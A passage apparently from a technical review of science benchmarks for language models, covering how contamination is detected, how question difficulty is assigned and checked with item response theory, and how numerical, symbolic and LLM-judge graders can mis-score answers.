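Memorization may explain some of the rest, but random numbers can cause other problems. Zhou and colleagues draw each quantity independently from a plausible range, so values that are reasonable separately may be odd in combination. This might have contributed to o3's fall from 82% to 50% in biology, where calculation errors were less dominant.

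*SciDA* could support a better test because more than a fifth of its problems are original or come from private collections. Memorization should have little effect on scores for these problems, so any drop would mostly reflect the added difficulty. A tester could subtract that drop from the drop on public problems.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) made three numerical variants of each of 100 physics problems for *ABench-Physics*. Scores fell by an average of 22.5 points across 15 models. For example, o3 went from 79% on the static questions to 51% on the variants, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning went from 75% to 53%.

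Most or all of this drop could come from the scoring method. A model earned credit for a static question by answering it correctly once, but earned credit for the variants only if it solved all three. If a model with no memory of the problems solves each variant with probability $p$, independently of the others, it will solve all three with probability $p^3$, which is 49% when $p$ is 79%. Real attempts are not independent, because some problems are easier than others, so a model with no memory of the problems would normally score between $p^3$ and $p$. All 15 models scored in that range. The researchers had also rewritten the problems' scenarios before testing, so even the static questions were not exact copies of published ones.

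In *MATHCONSTRUCT*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on several variants of 121 competition mathematics problems and scored the same answers in two ways. o3-mini got 60.5% of variants right on average but solved every variant of only 41.3% of problems. For o1 the figures were 44.9% and 24.8%. Requiring a model to solve every variant therefore lowered both models' scores by about 20 percentage points.

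To measure how a problem's difficulty changes with its numbers, the same researchers gave a Gemini model 24 variants of each of ten problems, some trivially small and some impractically large. The model solved nearly all of the smallest, but its accuracy fell as the required answers got longer. To be fair, variants therefore have to require about as much calculation and writing as the original.

Another option is to change a problem's variable names and wording but keep its numbers. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) includes 100 altered problems from a university mathematics competition. Of these, 63 have new variable names and wording but the same answer, and the other 37 also have new constants. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9% on the original set and 19.6 points lower on the altered problems. New variable names add no arithmetic, so a large drop on the 63 problems alone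 would be better evidence of memorization than the combined figure.

### Changing the words

A rephrasing test changes only the wording of a problem and keeps the numbers and the answer. Balunović and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the problems in MathConstruct, then gave both versions to 12 models. The scores were very close except for o1-mini, which did 4.0 points worse on the rewritten problems, with a margin of error of 3.6.

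That difference would count as significant in a single test, but the team ran 12. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{12}$, or about 46%. After a standard correction for multiple tests, the o1-mini result was no longer significant.

The result is evidence against memorization of exact wording, but seven of the 12 models scored below 8% on the benchmark, so memorization could have added little to their scores. The test also left out the two best models, o1 and o3-mini. The team had altered many of the competition problems before the test and expected little contamination. More generally, a model that has learned a problem's key idea can still use it when the wording changes, as Olmo 3 did after training on rewritten puzzles.

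### Private questions and markers

Keeping questions private can prevent contamination. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierScience released some questions and kept others back, so a tester can look for models that do unusually well on the public ones. CritPt published nearly all its questions but few answers. This stops a model from learning the withheld answers, but someone can still solve a public question and post the solution.

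*Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the drawbacks of keeping benchmark questions private. Outsiders can't study a model's errors in detail, and everyone depends on one organisation to do the scoring. The questions may not stay private anyway, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. The benchmark's owners therefore need an agreement that the developer won't keep the questions or train on them.

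As a compromise, the builder can publish the questions in an encrypted file and give the key to people who want to run the test, so a crawler collects only unreadable text. The protection ends if someone posts the key or the decrypted questions.

A *canary string* is a unique sequence of characters that a builder puts in every file of a benchmark. A developer can search the training data for the string and remove any files that contain it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on at least one of those files. But canaries depend on the developer's cooperation, and they don't help when someone copies a question into a forum without the string.

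Encryption and canaries protect only the benchmark's copy of a question. If a problem comes from a public olympiad, the original paper and solution remain online, so these measures are much more useful for newly written questions.

### Looking up answers during a test

A model that can search the web while it answers may find a question and its solution during the test, even if neither was in its training data. Web search also defeats the release-date check, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could now find the 2025 olympiad solutions online.

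Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this with six sets of medical questions. They distinguish three kinds of leak:

- *Benchmark metadata*: search results include pages about the benchmark itself, or sites known to host its questions.
- *Question context*: the model opens a page that contains the question's wording or source, but not the answer.
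- *Explicit answer*: the model opens a page with both the question and the answer.

The main tests used Tongyi Deep Research, an open system whose searches the researchers could inspect. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, it found pages with the answers to about a quarter of the questions. It scored 72% without web access and 87% with it. Some of that gain came from useful research, but copied answers must have contributed. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another older set.

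Newer questions leaked less. Among 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Tongyi found the answers to three, so copying them could have raised its score by at most 2 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that search-time contamination of all kinds raised scores by up to 4% on the benchmark's biology and chemistry questions. They assume in their comparisons that leaked and unleaked questions are equally difficult, which may not be true.

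The simplest remedy is to turn off web search. If search is part of what the test measures, Wang and colleagues recommend running the model in an isolated environment that blocks pages with benchmark answers, and publishing its searches so that others can check them. People also repost exam questions on forums and revision sites, so blocking well-known benchmark sites isn't enough.

### The methods compared

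Olympiad problems can't become secret again once they are public. The best protection is probably to test models with web search off on each new exam paper before the organisers publish the solutions, and to record each model's exact version. For older papers, a tester can compare scores on the original problems with scores on variants of similar difficulty, using the same counting rule for both.

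| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap search | Copies with little or no rewording | Paraphrases, translations and all unpublished training data |
| Embedding search with a judge | Many paraphrases and problems with new numbers | Pairs below the cutoff, the judge's mistakes and all unpublished training data |
| Release dates | Exams that were public before a model's release | Older versions of a problem and unannounced model updates |
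| Changed numbers | Memorized answers | Memorized methods; added difficulty can also look like contamination |
| Rephrasing | Reliance on exact wording | Memorized ideas and methods |
| Private questions | Unusually high scores on the public questions | Leaks of the private questions themselves |
| Canary strings | Copies of the benchmark's own files | Questions copied without the string, and the original exam papers |
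| Search logs | Answers that a model looks up during the test | Anything the model learned in training |

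## Setting difficulty levels and checking that they hold

A benchmark builder can assign difficulty in five main ways, and each one measures something else as well.

| Method | What the builder uses | What it confuses with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The name of the course, olympiad or journal | The source's reputation |
| Organisers' labels | A rating by the people who set the questions | What their students have been taught |
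| Human scores | Marks or medal cut-offs | The strength of the people who sat the exam |
| Length | The number of steps or subparts | Long but routine work |
| Model failures | The share of models that get the question wrong | The choice of models, and mistakes in the answer key |

### "Olympiad" is not one level

Zhao and colleagues tested GLM-5.1, a Chinese model from April 2026, on all thirteen ScienceArena exams. It scored 150 out of 150 on the 2026 USA Physics Olympiad but 8.2 out of 30 (27%) on the 2025 European Physics Olympiad.

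Some of the gap between the two exams could come from differences in input and grading. Every model received only text for the European exam. For the American exam, models that could read images received the original question pages, and the rest received a checked text version. The American exam also had a newer and stricter grading procedure.

The text-only protocol probably doesn't explain most of GLM-5.1's low European score, which tied for last. The model took the 2025 Asian Physics Olympiad under the same protocol and scored 28.4 out of 30, the second-best result of the 14 models tested. Random variation is also an unlikely explanation, since three other models' scores varied by at most 2.5 points when the team repeated a 30-point physics exam.

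Zhao and colleagues class both the Asian and European exams as "continental", so a finer label based on the type of contest wouldn't have separated them. The models averaged 24.8 on the Asian exam and 15.5 on the European one. But GLM-5.1 scored 20 points lower on the European exam, about twice the average drop, so an exam's difficulty also depends on which model is taking it.

### Ratings by organisers and authors

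The organisers of the Estonian Physics Olympiad rate their problems from 1 to 10. Yang tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 131 rated problems and used a rule-based grader.

| Rating | Problems | Solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| 2 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 27 | 10 | 37% |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 9 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
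| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The model did better at level 5 than at levels 2, 3 and 4, and just as well at level 9 as at level 2, so the decline is less steady than Yang's description of it as near-monotonic suggests. The zeros mean little because the groups are so small. A model that solves one problem in five will miss all nine problems in a group about 13% of the time.

A coarser scale fits the results better. Claude solved 59% of the problems rated 1, 26% of those rated 2 to 5, and 12% of those rated 6 to 10. The difference between the last two groups could still be due to chance, particularly because the groups were chosen after the results were known.

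A benchmark with ten difficulty levels needs far more than 131 problems. Even with 50 problems per level and scores near 50%, the scores on two neighbouring levels have to differ by about 20 points before the gap is clearly more than noise.

Yang also notes that the organisers set these ratings for students. A problem may deserve a high rating because few entrants have studied the mathematics it needs, but a language model's training data usually covers all of it.

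Textbook authors' difficulty ratings matched model accuracy better in a larger test. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) gave o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, about 1,200 problems from *Fundamentals of Physics*, five times each. This standard university textbook labels each problem easy, medium or hard. Accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points from easy to medium and by another 4 from medium to hard, though only about 90 of the problems were hard.

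Images affected the model's scores more than the difficulty ratings did. The model solved 96% of the text-only problems and 79% of those with images. If one level of a benchmark has more images than another, a drop in scores between them may come mostly from the images rather than from harder physics. Builders should therefore compare levels separately for questions with and without images.

### Human scores and medal cut-offs

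Human scores are better evidence than a difficulty rating because they come from people who attempted the questions, but they still depend on who those people were. At the 2025 olympiads, a gold medal required 78% of the theory marks in physics and 61% in chemistry. The chemistry paper may have been harder, but different students sat it and a different jury marked it.

Olympiads award medals largely by rank, so a stronger group of contestants would raise the medal cut-off on the same exam. Zhao and colleagues don't assign medals on national exams, because countries select their contestants and award their prizes in different ways.

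Medal levels are also unevenly spaced. In chemistry, the gold and silver cut-offs were 7.9 points apart, but silver and bronze were only 2.4 points apart. A cut-off describes a whole exam paper, which may contain both easy and very hard questions, so a builder needs the contestants' average mark on each question to sort them individually.

### Length and number of steps

A long solution gives a model more chances to go wrong. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete four steps correctly 81% of the time, ten steps 60% of the time and twenty steps 36% of the time.

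Lama and colleagues found a similar pattern in astronomy. They sorted the 204 olympiad questions that need no image into 53 short, 78 medium and 73 long ones. Every model they compared scored lower on the medium questions than on the short ones, and lower still on the long ones.

This is weaker evidence about length than it seems. Lama and colleagues assigned the categories by judging each problem's structure, number of subparts and likely depth of reasoning, not by counting words or steps. Problems that looked hard were therefore more likely to go into the "long" group, so the fall in scores partly reflects the researchers' ability to recognise hard problems.

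Counting the steps in the official solution would be more objective, but it would rate a routine twenty-step calculation as harder than a problem whose three-line solution depends on an unusual idea. Olympiad juries like to set problems of the second kind.

### Failure rates and Astro-QA's weighted score

The remaining method is to test a group of models and call a question hard if most of them fail. Li and colleagues used this to weight the scores in Astro-QA, their astronomy set. If $c_i$ of $M$ models answer question $i$ correctly, its difficulty coefficient is

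$$D_i = 1 - \frac{c_i}{M} + 0.2.$$

Because of the 0.2, a question still counts toward the score when every model can answer it. Li and colleagues tested 27 models, so a question that 24 answered correctly has a coefficient of 0.31, and one that only 3 answered correctly has 1.09.

Each type of question also has a base score:

| Question type | Points for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| True or false | $0.5 \times D_i$ |
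| One correct option out of four | $1 \times D_i$ |
| One correct option out of five | $1.2 \times D_i$ |
| Several correct options | 2, or 0.5 for an incomplete answer with no wrong option |
| Matching | 3 |
| Written answer | Up to 5, depending on similarity to the reference answer |

A model's *DGscore* is the sum of these points. On four-option questions, the harder of the two examples above is worth 3.5 times as much as the easier one.

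Li and colleagues also used the coefficients to define levels for the single-choice and true-or-false questions. A question is easy if at least 19 of the 27 models answered it correctly and hard if at most 5 did. Of these questions, 45.3% are easy, 42.1% normal and 12.6% hard.

Guessing distorts these levels. If all 27 models guess once on a four-option question, about seven will be right, and the question will most likely count as normal even though no model knew the answer. On most of the four-option questions in the hard group, the models did worse than they would have by guessing. Some of these questions probably exploit a common misconception, and others may have the wrong reference answer. Li and colleagues also scored the best of five answers to each question, which makes the distortion worse.

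The coefficients also depend on which models are tested. Eight of the 27 are Qwen models or built on one, so a knowledge gap shared by the Qwen family can make a question look hard. If Li and colleagues repeated the test with models from late 2026, many of the hard questions would probably become easy, and the old and new DGscores would not be comparable.

### How the mix of levels changes a ranking

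The share of easy questions can decide which of two models ranks first. If model X scores 95% on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, while model Y scores 80% and 40%, X has the higher overall score only when more than about 57% of the questions are easy.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall, if 80% are easy | Overall, if 40% are easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 20% | **80%** | 50% |
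| Y | 80% | 40% | 72% | **56%** |

Suppose model X scores 95 on easy questions and 20 on hard ones, while model Y scores 80 and 40. If 80% of the questions are easy, X scores $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 20 = 80$ overall and leads by 8 points. If 40% are easy, Y leads by 6 points. X leads when more than four sevenths of the questions are easy, and Y leads when fewer are.

A benchmark should report each level separately. If the benchmark also needs a single score, its builder should publish the weights, even if they are equal, and check whether other reasonable weights would change the models' ranking. In ScienceArena, GPT-5.5 ranks first if the average covers the four exams from 2026 and fifth if it covers all thirteen, although the change of protocol may contribute to this difference.

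### Item response theory

Astro-QA's matching questions are worth three points each because Li and colleagues considered them difficult. ChatGLM2-6B, a small model, answered only 7% of them correctly, compared with 30% of the four-option questions. But GPT-4o did better on the matching questions (94%) than on the four-option ones (86%), so no single difficulty weight can describe both models' results.

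*Item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each question a second number to deal with this. The probability that a model answers an item correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

- $\theta$ (theta) is the model's *ability*.
- $b$ is the item's *difficulty*. A model whose ability equals $b$ has a 50% chance of answering correctly.
- $a$ is the item's *discrimination*, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.
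- $e$ is the constant 2.718….

Here are two items with the same difficulty, $b = 1$, but different discriminations.

| Ability $\theta$ | Item with $a = 2$ | Item with $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 44% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 56% |

For the bottom row of the first item, $a(\theta-b) = 2 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the probability of a correct answer is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. Between the strongest and weakest of these models, this probability differs by 46 percentage points on the first item but by only 12 on the second.

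A tester estimates the values from a table of which models answered which items correctly. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those results most probable. Two models with the same number of correct answers can get different ability estimates, because items with high discrimination count for more.

The simplest version, the *Rasch model*, assumes that all items discriminate equally. This assumption seems wrong for language models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted both versions to eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight.

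An item gives the most information about a model when the item's difficulty is close to the model's ability. The information is $a^2P(1-P)$. At $\theta = b$, this equals 1 for the first item in the table and 0.0625 for the second, so one answer to the first item gives as much information as 16 answers to the second.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this to shorten tests. They fitted item values to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU, and then tested new models adaptively. After each answer, the program updated its estimate of the model's ability and picked the most informative item left, so the difficulty of the questions rose or fell with the model's performance.

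To check whether the estimates were valid, Hofmann and colleagues used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests similar abilities. They measured the average error in rank positions.

| Method | 10 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 |
| Random questions, IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive questions, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 |

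With ten questions, the full method halved the error, but with 500 it made little difference. IRT would therefore help most where each question is expensive to run or grade, as research problems often are. However, the test used six open models at various stages of pretraining, much weaker than current leading models, and none of the six benchmarks contains research-level science.

### What item response theory needs and where it fails

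IRT needs results for every item from many models of varying ability. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of IRT to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, but used results from only 12 models. This version estimates four numbers per item: difficulty, discrimination, a guessing rate (the lowest possible chance of success) and *feasibility* (the highest). The estimates for each item therefore rest on at most 12 right-or-wrong results.

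Zhou and colleagues report that item difficulties rarely exceed 1.0, while the best models have abilities above 3.0. They conclude that even the hardest items are well below the level of those models. This may be true of many older benchmarks, but the method could exaggerate the gap. If the best models fail an item, the program can fit that result with either a high difficulty or a low feasibility, and 12 results can't distinguish the two very well. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, extra parameters of this kind rarely improved the fit, though guessing matters more on multiple-choice science questions than on safety tests.

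IRT also works poorly at the top of the difficulty scale, where it matters most for a research level. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no model has solved all receive the same maximum difficulty. Some may be just out of reach and others years away, but there is no way to distinguish them from the data until a model solves one. The difficulty values therefore need regular updates with results from new models.

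Difficulty can also become meaningless when an item barely discriminates. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates difficulty by dividing a fitted number by the item's discrimination. If the fitted number is 0.5, the difficulty is 0.5 when the discrimination is 1, but 10 when the discrimination is 0.05. At such low discrimination, a tiny change in the data can change the difficulty greatly, and a single item can dominate the average difficulty of a whole subject.

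The same work found that three mathematics subjects in MMLU, including abstract algebra, were relatively hard but separated the models only weakly, so a harder level doesn't always rank models better.

A further assumption is that one ability explains all of a model's answers. GLM-5.1 came second on one of the Asian and European olympiads and tied for last on the other, which is hard to reconcile with this assumption. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the Rasch model to such cases by placing every model and item on a two-dimensional map, where the chance of success falls with the distance between them. If a model would have a 73% chance of solving an item at its own point on the map, the chance drops to 27% when the item is two units away. Testers can look for a model's specific weaknesses in groups of items that are far from it but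 close to other models.

The standard method assumes that answers are independent once it accounts for ability. The subparts of an olympiad problem often violate this assumption because early mistakes carry over into later answers. A tester can treat the whole problem as one item, but that leaves far fewer items to fit, and partial marks then require a different formula.

### Does human difficulty predict model difficulty?

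A builder could set difficulty levels from students' exam results alone if people and models found the same questions hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, using four exams for which they had difficulty values from real students. They gave the questions to 21 language models, used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for them, and compared the two orders using rank correlation, where 1 means that the orders are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated.

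| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation | Questions hardest for people that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32.2% |

The last column covers the third of the questions that people found hardest. In medicine, nearly all the models could answer most of these. More than 90% of the models solved three quarters of the whole medical set, so the questions varied little in how hard they were for models, which helps explain the low correlation. The SAT questions have only three difficulty labels, which limits the correlation there too. The true relationship between human and model difficulty is probably somewhat stronger than the table suggests, but still weak.

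The mismatch on these exams was almost entirely in questions that were hard for people, which often weren't hard for models. Among the third of the questions that people found easiest, at most 1.3% in any exam were answered wrongly by more than half the models.

Images can reverse this. Bralin and Rebello found that o4-mini solved every text-only problem in the textbook's beginner-level chapter on motion in a straight line, but scored only 46% on the ten problems with images. The SAT sets contained no questions that depend on a figure.

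Other kinds of test also give mixed evidence on whether questions that are hard for people are hard for models. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people had solved, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people had failed to solve in all three attempts. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) found no clear fall in models' scores across the official difficulty levels of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, although human scores drop significantly. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that on Japanese quizzes, models had relatively more trouble than people with numerical answers and with answers that have no Wikipedia article.

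None of these tests used olympiad or research science. The Estonian results are closer to the subject, but they cover only one model and 131 problems. They suggest that human ratings can identify the easiest problems but are little help in ranking the rest.

A language model's difficulty ratings are not a good substitute for human data. Li, Chen and colleagues gave 21 models the questions with their correct answers and asked how difficult students would find them. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the real difficulty values. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34.

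A builder should record human difficulty and model difficulty in separate fields, noting the group of people behind the first, and the models and test date behind the second. Human difficulty allows comparisons with students and stays fixed as models improve. Model difficulty shows which questions can still distinguish between current models, and it needs updating whenever a much stronger model appears.

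## Grading the answers

A grader that keeps rejecting correct answers to a question lowers models' scores and makes the question look harder than it is. A builder who sets difficulty levels by how often models fail will then put the question in the wrong level. These are the main kinds of grader, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Grader | How it works | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice key | Compares a letter with the key | Misses a right choice in an unexpected format |
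| Numerical tolerance | Accepts numbers close enough to the reference | Applies an unsuitable tolerance or misreads a unit |
| Symbolic comparison | Tests whether two formulas are equal | Fails to read a correct formula |
| LLM judge with a reference answer | Decides whether the reply matches the reference | Accepts a near miss |
| LLM judge with a rubric | Awards points for each step | Gives credit for a vague or missing step |
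| Human expert | Marks the reply like an exam script | Marks inconsistently over a long batch |

### Letters, numbers and formulas

Grading with an answer key leaves no room for opinion, but like any method that looks for the answer in a fixed place, it also tests whether the model follows instructions. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, put its final answer in the required box on only 137 of the 500 PhysOlym-A problems. It scored 0% with Yang's rule-based grader and 7% with an LLM judge that could also read the end of an unboxed reply.

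For numbers, the usual rule is to accept an answer $x$ if it differs from the reference $x_0$ by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$:

$$|x-x_0| \leq \varepsilon\,|x_0|.$$

If the reference answer is zero, a relative tolerance accepts only an exact zero, so the builder has to set an absolute margin for such items. The relative tolerance also has to be the same throughout training and testing. Yang trained Physics-R1 with a tolerance of 1%, but the instructions for the LLM judge on PhysOlym-A allow 2%. An answer that is 1.5% off would therefore earn no reward in training but count as correct in the test.

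Formulas are harder because one quantity can take many forms. In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls touch one another on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top and pushes them apart. Each ball weighs $P$, and the solver has to find the tension in the rope. The reference answer is $\sqrt{6}P/18$, and GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by $\sqrt{6}$ gives

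$$\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}=\frac{\sqrt{6}\,P}{3\times 6}=\frac{\sqrt{6}\,P}{18}.$$

The two are equal, yet Ansari and colleagues found that PHYBench's own grader had given the model zero.

That grader calculates an *expression edit distance* (EED) score, which Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, designed to give partial credit for formulas that are nearly right. It works in four steps:

1. Take the last boxed formula from the reply and clean up its typesetting.
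2. Convert it for SymPy, an algebra program, and simplify both it and the reference.
3. If the two are equal, award 100 points.
4. Otherwise, draw each formula as a tree of numbers, symbols and operations, and count the fewest nodes to insert, delete or change to turn one tree into the other.

The relative distance $r$ is that count divided by the number of nodes in the reference tree. A wrong formula scores $60-100r$, or zero if $r$ is 0.6 or more.

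Suppose the reference is $2L\sin\omega t$ and the model answers $2L\sin 2\omega t$. Counting each product as one node, the reference tree has seven nodes: two products, the sine, the number 2, and the symbols $L$, $\omega$ and $t$. The model's tree has one extra node, so $r=1/7$ and the score is about 46. Because a large connected piece is often a single physical term, adding or removing one counts as fewer edits than changing its nodes one by one, so a missing ten-node term counts as 8 edits.

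None of this explains why the rope answer scored zero. SymPy automatically rewrites $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ as $\sqrt{6}P/18$, so the trees should have been identical. The error probably occurred in the first two steps, because the program also returns zero if it fails to extract, convert or simplify a formula. In their audit of six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues classified 40 of the 56 PHYBench questions they reviewed as cases of grading error. A grader should record "could not read" separately from "wrong", so that someone can check the unreadable answers.

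Even when the program works, EED scores give only rough partial credit. One wrong node lowers the score by 33 points in a three-node answer but by 5 points in a twenty-node answer. As Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, the score also doesn't reflect whether a formula has the right physical dimensions, so writing $v$ for $v^2$ may lower it no more than writing 2 for 4.

PHYBench calculates that 500 problems scored by expression edit distance (EED) are as informative as about 1,500 scored right or wrong. But the calculation divides each model's uncertainty by its score, which favours any measure that gives higher scores. A fairer test is how clearly the measure separates two models. In the paper's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-4o by 34.1 points on EED and 29.8 on accuracy, with standard errors of about 2.0 and 2.2. By this test, using EED is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many problems,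 rather than three times. Accuracy separates o3 from o4-mini slightly better than EED does.

### Why similar wording is a poor guide

Some benchmarks score written answers by their resemblance to the reference. Lama and colleagues compared four such measures with an LLM judge's marks on their astronomy questions:

- *BLEU* finds what share of the reply's one- to four-word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes short replies.
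- *ROUGE-L* finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between.
- *BERTScore* represents each word in its context as a list of numbers and matches it with the closest word in the other text.
- *Cosine similarity* compares a single list of numbers for each whole text, as in the search for near-duplicates.

The gravitational atom shows what can go wrong. Suppose the reference is "The radius of the orbit is 1.2 × 10²⁹ m", and a model gives the same sentence with 10²⁶. Counting numbers and symbols as words, nine of the ten words match, so ROUGE-L is 0.9. The matching shares for sequences of one, two, three and four words are 9/10, 7/9, 6/8 and 5/7, and BLEU is their geometric mean:

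$$\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\times\tfrac{7}{9}\times\tfrac{6}{8}\times\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.78.$$

The answer is too small by a factor of a thousand. "Roughly 13 trillion light years" is correct and scores zero on both measures.

Across 14 models, the measures had these correlations with judged correctness:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.68 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.66 |
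| BERTScore | −0.11 |
| BLEU | −0.60 |

Models with higher BLEU scores therefore tended to earn fewer marks. Llama 3.1 8B earned under 2% of the marks with a BLEU score of 0.019, while GPT-5.5 earned 67% with a score of 0.013. All the BLEU scores were close to zero, so small differences in style could determine the order. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 14 models. The 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.86 to −0.10 for BLEU and −0.61 to 0.45 for BERTScore.

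The positive correlations for ROUGE-L and cosine similarity don't show that those measures grade answers reliably either. The correlations compare averages for whole models, and a measure can rank models fairly well without reliably separating right answers from wrong ones. Llama 3.1 70B, which earned 26% of the marks, had the highest cosine similarity. Astro-QA's similarity-based marks for written answers may have the same weakness.

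### Judges calibrated against medalists

An LLM judge can recognise equivalent formulas and different wordings of the same answer, but it has to interpret its instructions. On PhysOlym-A, Yang's judge receives the reference solution and the model's final answer, and replies with a single yes or no. It should accept equivalent algebra and reject a different sign or functional form.

Such rules can lead a judge to grade an answer wrongly when its sign is a matter of convention. A question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the force between the ends of a thermally isolated polymer at small extensions. GPT-5.6-Sol gave a general formula and its small-extension limit, with a minus sign to show attraction. The reference answer gives only the size of the force in that limit. Ansari and colleagues report that the grader rejected the model's answer, although their reviewer considered the two answers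 equivalent.

Zhao and colleagues compared LLM judges with human graders. For each science, they recruited two olympiad gold medalists, who marked answers together and settled any differences. The medalists gave 525 marks on five models' answers to the 2025 international physics and chemistry exams. The totals from two LLM judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were within one point of the medalists' total for every model on both exams, out of 30 points in physics and 60 in chemistry.

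The judge receives the question, official answer, worked solution, rubric, maximum score and the reply, and must return a score and evidence for each part of the rubric. A program then checks the format and totals. Zhao and colleagues reached that close agreement only after they added the medalists' reasons, required separate sub-scores and wrote rules for known problems, such as wrong chemistry answers that look like the right one.

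The medalists' comments also led to a strict rule that graders must not fill in what a model leaves out. On one chemistry problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro described partly reasonable reactions but used the wrong carbon skeleton throughout, and the medalists gave it no points for the three structures.

This is good evidence that a carefully prepared judge can reproduce expert totals, but the team measured the agreement on the same answers it had used to tune the judge, so agreement might be lower on a new exam. Mistakes that cancel out also don't show up in the totals. On the physics exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from the medalists by an average of 0.066 points on each of 40 subparts, or about 2.6 points per exam, yet its totals were at most one point off. In chemistry, Gemini 3.5 Flash was off by an average of 14% of a subpart's marks.

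Answers involving molecular structures were the hardest to grade. On 50 such answers, four judges gave at least half a point too much 5, 8, 9 and 21 times. A chemistry benchmark with many structures therefore still needs a chemist for grading.

### Changing the judge

Lama and colleagues used GPT-5 to mark each astronomy answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the same 204 answers from each of five models.

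| Model | Average with GPT-5 | Average with Claude | Identical marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.43 | 0.53 | 62% |
| AstroSage 70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.33 | 0.49 | 61% |

The top two models ranked the same under both judges, but the bottom two swapped places. AstroSage 70B, an astronomy model, was half a percentage point ahead of GPT-OSS 20B with GPT-5 as judge and 12.5 points behind with Claude. Without human marks, there is no way to tell which judge was more accurate. Bias towards models from the judge's own developer does not obviously explain the difference, since GPT-OSS 20B comes from the same developer as GPT-5 but did much better with Claude.

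Yang found larger shifts in scores after replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader with Qwen3-32B, an open model, and keeping the instructions the same. Qwen gave higher scores in every comparison, by 1.5 to 37.1 points. Some of the results are below, with one training run shown for Physics-R1.

| Model | Benchmark | Claude as judge | Qwen as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-R1 | PhysReason | 32.2% | 51.9% |
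| Qwen3-VL-32B | PhysReason | 25.1% | 62.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | PhysReason | 13.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | OlympiadBench physics | 53.9% | 57.5% |

Physics-R1 led Qwen3-VL-32B by 7 points on PhysReason with Claude as the judge and trailed by 10 with Qwen as the judge. General leniency can't explain this reversal, because a judge that accepted the same share of every model's wrong answers would raise all the scores without changing their order. The scores and agreement rates imply that the Qwen judge accepted about 32% of the Physics-R1 answers that Claude had rejected, and 51% of those from Qwen3-VL-32B. Qwen3-VL-32B may have written more nearly correct answers, or the Qwen judge may have favoured a style like its own.

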